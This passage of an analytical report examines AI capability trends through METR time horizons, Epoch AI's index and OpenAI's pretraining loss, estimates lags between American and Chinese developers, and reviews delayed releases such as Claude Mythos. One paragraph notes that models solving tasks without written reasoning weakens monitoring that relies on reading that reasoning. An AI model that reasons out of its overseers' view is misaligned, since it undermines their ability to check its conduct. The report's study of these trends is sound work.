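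Careful small experiments can still identify which designs improve with scale. Lourie and colleagues used models of up to 268 million parameters to study where a Transformer should rescale its internal signals, a question that had taken the field years to settle. They found that rescaling before each processing step, now the usual practice, works better as models grow. They trust small experiments less for predicting exactly how well a large model will perform. But Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale.

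The ablation study also stops at 2023 and covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the shift to models that reason at length before answering. By one estimate, that shift had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. Outside researchers can only remove ideas they know about, so no public ablation can include a method that one company has kept secret. Such a method would be the best candidate for a pivotal contribution.

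## Trend lines and jumps in measured AI progress

Outsiders cannot remove a secret method from a model to see what it contributed, but if the method is powerful, the developer's models should stand out when researchers test them. Two research groups publish measures that cover several years of frontier models. METR, a group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, combines scores from many tests into one index.

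### METR's time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and hired professionals to find out how long most of them take. It runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people take, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

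The horizons grow exponentially, so METR summarises their growth with a doubling time. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the current estimate as 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. At 129 days, horizons grow about sevenfold a year, with a range of fivefold to elevenfold across the interval.

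The estimate for a single model is far less certain. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, which was two months older. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that the interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. At 129 days per doubling, that range covers 16 months of progress, so the chart cannot show whether one developer is a few months ahead. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks do not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

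Critics also doubt that the trend describes real work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, although METR finds a very similar trend at 80% success. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. In that data, the length of the real tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. If a capability threshold depends on messy real work, AI may reach it later than the chart suggests.

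### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Epoch AI's index gives each model one score for general ability. It estimates how hard each test is from the results of models that took several of the same tests, and gives more weight to success on harder ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so equal increases in score may not mean equal gains in ability.

Epoch AI finds the trend by fitting a straight line through the models that set a record when they came out. The record rose by 6 points a year before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, and has risen by 14 points a year since. All 13 record-setting models since then lie within 2.2 points of the newer line, which is about two months of progress. Since the end of 2024, no record has beaten the one before by more than 3.2 points.

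The scores are uncertain. Claude Fable 5 set the last record in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and its score has a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to five and a half months of progress. The forecast band for a new record in mid-November 2026 ran from about 164 to 174.

The trend is smooth partly because it combines several developers. OpenAI set ten of the 13 records. Without its models, the best score would have stayed at about 147 from July to November 2025, jumped by six points when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and jumped by almost five more with Fable 5. This line is bumpier than the real one but reaches the same score by June 2026. That supports the view that OpenAI is replaceable, but the rivals' scores still reflect what they had learned from OpenAI's models.

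The bend in 2024 could support the opposite view, because it coincides with one developer's new kind of model, but the trend line doesn't show how soon another developer would have released one. Epoch AI also looked for the same acceleration in four measures and found none in one of them, an index built from WeirdML V2. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent training on tasks of this kind.

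### Jumps in particular abilities

A smooth overall trend can hide sharp differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A rising time horizon partly reflects models going from consistently failing at particular tasks to reliably completing them.

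Hacking has produced some of the clearest jumps. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at turning software flaws into working attacks. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. If every rival had been exactly on trend, that level of ability to exploit flaws would have arrived about seven months later without Anthropic. Rivals may also have been ahead of trend, which would have made the delay shorter.

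Marcus notes that the same model was not far off trend on Epoch AI's general index. Such judgements depend heavily on where the new trend is taken to begin. In Anthropic's own analysis, as summarised in hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company's models improved by 67 points a year if the new trend starts with Claude Opus 4.6, but by 29 if it starts with Opus 4.5. The earlier rate was about 15 in both cases. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but thinks METR's data on Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

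The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a sharper jump in December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that models try to break into, had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never broke in, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did on every completed run. The institute had switched off the two newer models' safeguards, no defenders opposed them, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start.

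A gradual gain in reliability on each step could take models from never succeeding to always succeeding, because a break-in takes many steps, like the 50-step task described earlier. The danger still arrives abruptly, since no model could enter the network in July, but two could by December. All three models come from OpenAI, so the comparison cannot show how long a rival would have taken to do the same.

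The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 therefore scored about twice as high as its nearest competitor, but the best score had been doubling about every three months, so the gap amounts to only three or four months of progress, depending on the curve drawn between 2.5% and 41.3%.

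Some abilities have exceeded expectations by much more. Using data up to April 2026, researchers forecast that the time horizon for tasks models solve without writing out their reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the new model's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but this estimate is rough because the model solves nearly all the tasks in the set. The model therefore passed the 2028 forecast more than a year early and may have passed the 2030 forecast as well. This matters for safety because developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning.

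A jump can also come from how testers run a model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on a test built from unfamiliar games. With little reasoning allowed, Astra scored 17.5% in one set-up and 98.0% in another. With the most reasoning allowed, it scored 62.7% in the first and 98.6% in the second. Two developers with equally good models could therefore get very different scores if they used different set-ups.

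People also tend to report the tests on which a new model stands out, and among dozens of tests, a few will show a large jump by chance. These cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often abilities jump, but they do show that a single ability can be many months ahead of trend while a general index stays within about two months of its trend line.

### The acceleration in pretraining loss

General measures can also change pace suddenly. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the word or symbol that comes next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means a typical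 probability of 37% for the correct next symbol, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing its researchers' work.

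Dates extrapolated from the old trend line would now be far too late. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A faster pace also shrinks the effect of any one contribution on the date. An idea that lowers the loss by 0.01 brings the date forward by five and a half months at the old rate but only about three weeks at the new one, unless it also helps sustain the faster pace.

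The loss cannot be used to predict which abilities will appear at which level. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began after it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Nobody had predicted that this level would matter. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi replies that almost everything about the models was improving over the same period, so the lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics.

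The two general measures have also sped up at different times. According to thezvi, the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's gains came mostly from post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI's index accelerated in those years. In 2026 the loss began falling faster, while Epoch AI's index and a similar one from METR stayed on trend. METR suggests this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss measures one prediction at a time, but a model taking a test can write at length before it answers.

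The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, which could account for part of the acceleration. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. That change came in 2024, so although it could distort the older part of the curve, it would not by itself explain a break in 2026.

It is also unclear whether the acceleration is limited to OpenAI. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code, divided into symbols in the same way, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This is evidence that a second company can reach a similar level, but Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so its result is a poor guide to what an independent rival could do. Other developers have not published comparable figures.

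### Why one ability can cross a threshold early

Suppose an index gives equal weight to 20 abilities and normally rises by 14 points a year. If one developer's new model gains a year of progress in hacking and none in the other 19 abilities, the index rises by 0.7 points, the equivalent of 18 days. The uncertainty interval around Fable 5's score on Epoch AI's index is nine times as wide as that rise. The developer's model could therefore cross a hacking threshold months before its rivals without anyone being able to tell from the index.

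In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra only equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. Yet OpenAI found that Astra met its Critical threshold for hacking. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 may have been just as good at hacking, but we can't tell from the tie on the general index.

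Even equally advanced developers will reach a particular ability at different times. Suppose five developers work independently, and their dates for reaching one threshold follow a bell curve around the same average, with a standard deviation of four months. On average, the first will reach it 2.7 months before the second. As in the earlier model of separate races, removing a developer delays the threshold only if that developer would have come first. Each has a one-in-five chance of coming first, so removing any one of them delays the threshold by an expected 16 days.

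The effect is larger if one developer concentrates on the ability in question. If its average date for reaching the threshold is four months earlier than everyone else's, removing it delays the threshold by nearly two months. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index even when they are very capable in their own field, so a company that trains a model only for hacking could cross the threshold first while ranking far behind others in general ability.

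## How far apart the developers are, and why followers catch up

Researchers usually measure a developer's lag by finding how long ago the world's best model was as capable as the developer's best current model. Estimates from 2026 put Chinese developers from five weeks to a year behind American ones. The estimates vary because people chose different tests and counted the months differently.

### Estimates from 2026

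Epoch AI has used its capabilities index to compare Chinese models with American ones since 2023. In May 2026 it also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The two comparisons overlap because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in five fields, including hacking and mathematics. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) measured the lag of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July. The newest figures are Amodei's, from his essay announcing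 Anthropic's six-week postponement, as reported by Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models behind American ones | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models behind closed ones | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter definition |
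| AISI | Open-weight models behind closed ones, hacking only | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 behind American models, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 behind American models, Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Amodei, in Mathur | Chinese models behind American ones | November 2026 | 6 to 12 months |
| Amodei, in Mathur | Leading American companies behind one another | November 2026 | A few months |

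### Why the figures disagree

The estimated gap depends most on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public, found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, which is too close to the maximum to reveal any gap. But GPT-5.5 scored 78% to V4 Pro's 44% on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, and 71% to 32% on hacking.

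AISI looked for closed models that performed about as well as each open-weight model and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was four months behind closed models on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

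The same scores can also give several different lags, depending on how the lag is measured. For each day from January to late May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the record-holder was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This gave a lag of four months. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score gave a lag of six months. The average gap was 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at the frontier's usual 14 points a year.

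The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. A lag measured on the day of a follower's release is therefore shorter than its average over the following months. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat it on Epoch AI's index until May 2024, which accounts for the 14-month maximum in the table.

Kimi K3 shows how much these choices matter. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one company's tests of front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who argued that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month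 lag.

scaling01 disagreed. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and below Fable 5, which was 37 days older. That gives the short lag in the table, but 58% of the index's weight is on agent tasks and short coding problems. On Epoch AI's broader index, K3's preliminary score fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old model.

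The two governments' institutes found a larger difference in hacking. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, whereas the two best models finished it six and seven times. K3 would therefore have crossed a capability threshold that required only one complete attack, but would have been well short of one that required success in most attempts.

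Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap for this reason, and because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. AISI notes a smaller bias towards overstating the gap, because it did not tune its set-up to get the best out of open-weight models.

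If a leader has just crossed a threshold, the forward-looking lag (how long a follower will take to reach today's frontier) is more relevant than the backward-looking lag, which does not predict it. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models and estimated that they would match Mythos Preview's general ability in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. That is roughly twice K3's backward-looking lag on the same index, partly because Mythos Preview was well ahead of any model K3 had matched. The forecast assumes that Chinese developers keep improving at their recent rate, which may depend on having leaders to copy.

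### The leading American companies

If one American company withdrew, another American company would probably be the next to reach a threshold. Scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 allow a rough comparison of developers, with points converted into months at the frontier's trend of 14 points a year.

| Company | Best score | Model | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 159.4 | GPT-5.5 Pro | – |
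| Google | 156.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | 156.2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Meta | 155.1 | Muse Spark | 3.6 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | 151.6 | Kimi K2.6 | 6.6 |

These gaps fit Amodei's description of a few months, but the developers' order is uncertain. The interval around OpenAI's score, 155.8 to 167.5, includes the scores of the best Google and Anthropic models. The table also leaves out Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use at the time. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score at 161, which would put Anthropic more than a month ahead of OpenAI.

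Human judges ranked the companies differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives March ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494, OpenAI 1,481 and DeepSeek 1,424. If the points work like chess ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. These small differences in user preference are a poor guide to which company is closest to a dangerous capability threshold in hacking or biology.

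### How computing power is divided

Chinese developers stay within a year of the frontier with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so having little of it limits how many ideas a company can test as well as how large a model it can train.

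Individual training runs differ by a similar factor. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 about 5.8 × 10^24, one-eleventh as many. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147, although it may have used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5. The compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

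These figures give a rough idea of how much followers gain from better methods. If training computation grows 4.1-fold a year, as in the estimate cited earlier, a follower that always had a tenth of the leader's computation and used the same methods as the leader's older models would be about 20 months behind. To be only seven months behind, it has to match the leader's seven-month-old model using about 4.4 times less computation than the leader did. Some of that saving comes from general progress in methods, which also benefits leaders.

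Epoch AI doubts that the lag between American and Chinese developers will shrink much in the next two or three years, because American export controls limit China's access to chips and China cannot quickly expand its own production. The gap could widen if leading companies use their extra compute to run more AI systems that help with their research. Smuggled or rented chips could narrow it.

### Three ways to catch up

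A follower can invent better methods than the leader, copy the leader's methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Epoch AI points out that each of these closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold.

Of the three, only inventing better methods could by itself take a follower past the frontier. Companies short of compute have a reason to try risky ideas that would save a lot of it, while a leader may avoid risks on a huge training run because failure would cost much more. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to reduce the memory its models need and a cheaper method of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But testing ideas takes compute, and some of the best ones, such as the Transformer, bring larger benefits to whoever trains the largest models.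 Leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore expects the leaders to innovate faster, and notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models and reasoning models.

Copying takes less work than inventing because the follower skips many of the failed experiments. Methods spread when researchers change jobs or reconstruct a result from the little that a company has published. Followers also benefit from knowing that a result is possible, which Epoch AI calls the "four-minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon matched.

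Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to it. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design, but DeepMind did not publish the exact architecture or training method until the day RoseTTAFold came out. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and the team used roughly half as much computation.

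Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released the first versions of o1 in September 2024, and within months several other developers had reasoning models, some of which took several times less computation to train. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for o1, and 49.2% on a programming test, compared with 48.9%. On Epoch AI's broader index, R1 beat o1-mini, released in September, but not the full o1, released in December. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

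These cases don't show that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. It would take longer if the follower first had to work out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research. Leaders also copy followers, especially when followers publish their models, and hire staff from less well-equipped organisations.

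Epoch AI considers distillation, or training on a leader's outputs, the most promising of the three. Strictly, the term means training on all the probabilities the stronger model gives to possible next words. Outsiders normally can't see these, so they train on the model's written answers instead. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. At roughly 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each, that would be 100 billion tokens, compared with the 4 billion or so that DeepSeek used to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models.

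In that experiment, distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on a test of science questions and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Epoch AI thinks the reduction across a broad range of abilities is smaller, probably a few-fold. Smaller distilled models also retain less of the original model's ability. On a mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may do well on common tests and worse elsewhere. To learn to reason in many settings, a model also needs to practice through its own trial and error, which takes compute and special training environments.

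Putting the three together, Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully compete at the frontier, though a major new algorithm could change that.

### Whether a short lag makes a leader replaceable

The case that other developers could replace any one of them is strongest among the top American companies. They are two or three months apart on Epoch AI's index, about as long as one training run might take. A company that waited for a rival's release before starting to train could hardly follow that closely, so much of their work must go on in parallel. They can sometimes add a new method to an existing model faster than that, as Anthropic may have done after o1. A company that can reproduce a breakthrough in two weeks probably had most of what it needed beforehand. With several companies so close together, the loss of one would still leave others near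 the frontier.

However, the teams that followed AlphaFold 2 and o1 knew that somebody had already succeeded. RoseTTAFold took seven months to build, which shows how quickly good researchers can get close to a known result from an outline of the method, but not when they would have tried the same approach if DeepMind hadn't. Without OpenAI's example, the rivals that released reasoning models within months of o1 might have needed a few more months or a few more years.

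Chinese developers probably depend more on leaders than the American companies do on one another, since they have less compute for finding new methods themselves. The ChinaTalk figures above suggest that copying roughly halves their lag. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, particularly when judged by how far China would go on to push the frontier itself.

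But a follower that loses one leader can often copy another, as in the earlier model with two leaders. Some analysts trace which models have learned from which by looking at the words and phrases each model uses unusually often. Their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight this evidence deserves, but if DeepSeek did switch, a leader is fairly replaceable as a source of training data.

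The company that first shows a new method works is harder to replace. If OpenAI had not released o1, DeepSeek could have learned from Google that reasoning models were worth building only if Google had already built one. The short lags after o1 don't show whether OpenAI brought reasoning models forward by a few weeks or by more than a year. For a typical new model that uses known methods on a larger scale, the lag of two or three months between American companies is a better guide to the delay its absence would cause.

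### Data that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be the dates on which rivals began their own projects. If Google and Anthropic already had teams making progress on training reasoning models before September 2024, OpenAI's announcement may have changed little. If they assigned staff and chips to the problem only afterwards, the demonstration effect was probably large. Companies' experiment records would show when the work began, and outside evaluators with access to those records could publish the dates without revealing the methods.

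Periods of secrecy partly show how fast rivals progress without copying. For six weeks, only Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview, but that is too short to reveal much. The longer rivals search for a company's secret method without finding it, the stronger the evidence that the company's contribution was pivotal.

Restrictions on access could help distinguish distillation from other ways of catching up. If a leader withholds a model, followers that rely on its outputs should progress more slowly on abilities unique to that model but keep their pace on others. Kimi K3's weak hacking results, three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, fit this prediction. But open-weight models usually trail by four months or more in hacking, so K3 might have been behind anyway. Anthropic had also released Fable 5, a model with similar ability to Mythos Preview, five weeks before K3.

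The abilities in which followers do best may also suggest why they catch up. K3 was near the frontier in designing web pages and writing efficient code for AI chips, but far behind in hard mathematics and hacking. Distillation could produce this pattern if a model's answers transfer coding skill more easily than the ability to solve long, unfamiliar problems. Moonshot may also have concentrated on the skills its customers pay for. Its records of how much training data came from other companies' models, and for which subjects, would help distinguish these explanations.

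Changes in the speed of progress are easier for outsiders to observe, but harder to interpret. scaling01 found that since about August to October 2025, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. It suggests that large-scale distillation may have begun then. But the calculation followed the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, so it may partly reflect their luck. If American developers stopped the distillation of their models and the Chinese companies kept up this pace with the same chips, that would be good evidence that the Chinese companies could advance without the leaders' models.

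## Cases in which a developer held back or moved first

Companies rarely publish their experiment records, but outsiders can see some of the effects when a company changes course. Developers have several times withheld a model they could have released, and Anthropic has now postponed training one. OpenAI twice moved ahead of everyone else, with GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022.

### Delaying a release and delaying training

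If a company delays releasing a model that is above a capability threshold, AI has already reached that threshold, even if only the company's staff can use the model. The delay can still slow rivals, because they cannot train on the model's outputs, and it may cost the company revenue that would have paid for its next model.

Only a delay in training postpones the ability itself. Even then, the company may make up some of the lost time, because it starts the run with more chips and better methods. If its training computation grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate cited earlier for notable models, a run that starts six weeks later can use about 18% more computation.

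| Model | Period | What the developer delayed | First similar model from someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February–November 2019 | Full release | August 2019 |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | Summer 2022–March 2023 | Release | November 2022 or earlier |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | February–June 2026 | General release | April 2026 |
| Anthropic's next model | November 2026–January 2027 or later | Pretraining | Not yet known |

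OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version because it feared that people would misuse the model's output. It published the full model in November. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had released a copy of the same size. The case shows how quickly others could copy GPT-2 after OpenAI had described its method, but not how soon they would have developed it on their own.

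### The first Claude

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022. According to Amodei, the company held it back for about six months, partly to avoid setting off a race. A few partner companies tried it before the wider release in March 2023. Summer to March is more than six months, so the length of the delay depends on which start and end dates are used.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that period, on 30 November 2022. It had already finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, in August. The capability therefore existed even though Anthropic held Claude back, and Anthropic kept training models in the meantime.

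Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude may have changed when the commercial race began. If releasing Claude in September would have set off the same rush that ChatGPT did, the delay postponed that rush by about three months. The effect was smaller if a chatbot from a little-known start-up would have attracted less attention. When several developers have the same capability, the public gets it when the developer least willing to wait releases it.

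A shorter delay followed in February 2025, when Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's coverage, reports that Amodei ordered more tests while the company was closing a funding round that valued it at over $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful because of pressure from competitors. No public measure of the gap between developers is precise enough to detect the effect of a delay this short.

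### Claude Mythos

Accounts of the Mythos delay give different starting dates because Anthropic released the model in steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations, for use in defending software. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, to the public.

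In a reply to a critic, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June. That is a delay of 15 weeks, which Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, rounds up to four months. Companies normally test a new model for some weeks before releasing it, so the delay Anthropic chose may have been closer to the nine weeks after 7 April. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to restrict the release.

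OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability almost at once with GPT-5.5, which also came out in April. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6% and the next best model 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in two of ten attempts.

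Anthropic was soon ahead again. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

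OpenAI can't have trained GPT-5.5 on Mythos Preview's answers, because it had no public access to them. It also probably didn't build the model in the few weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so the two companies must have done most of the work in parallel. The Decoder reports that AISI attributes hacking ability largely to general improvements in programming and autonomy. Two companies making the same general improvements should reach similar hacking ability at about the same time.

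In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both new models were well above that trend. On Epoch AI's measure of models' ability to exploit flaws, Mythos Preview looked seven months ahead of trend, but its closest rival was also ahead. Without Anthropic, the world would probably have had a model with roughly this level of hacking ability within about two months of 24 February.

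Chinese developers took longer. Constantin reports that in October, six months after the April announcement, Anthropic described the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as nearly matching Mythos at exploiting flaws. Anthropic may not have used AISI's tests for this comparison. If the comparison is right, a Chinese developer closed most of the gap in exploiting flaws well before March 2027, when scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview's general ability.

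Amodei wrote that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". GPT-5.5's results suggest that the lead was smaller in hacking. He claims that the delay gave many companies time to secure their systems before models with this ability became widely available. GPT-5.5's release in April shortened that head start, although its safeguards may have stopped attackers from using its full ability. An unauthorised group also got access to Mythos despite the restriction, on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

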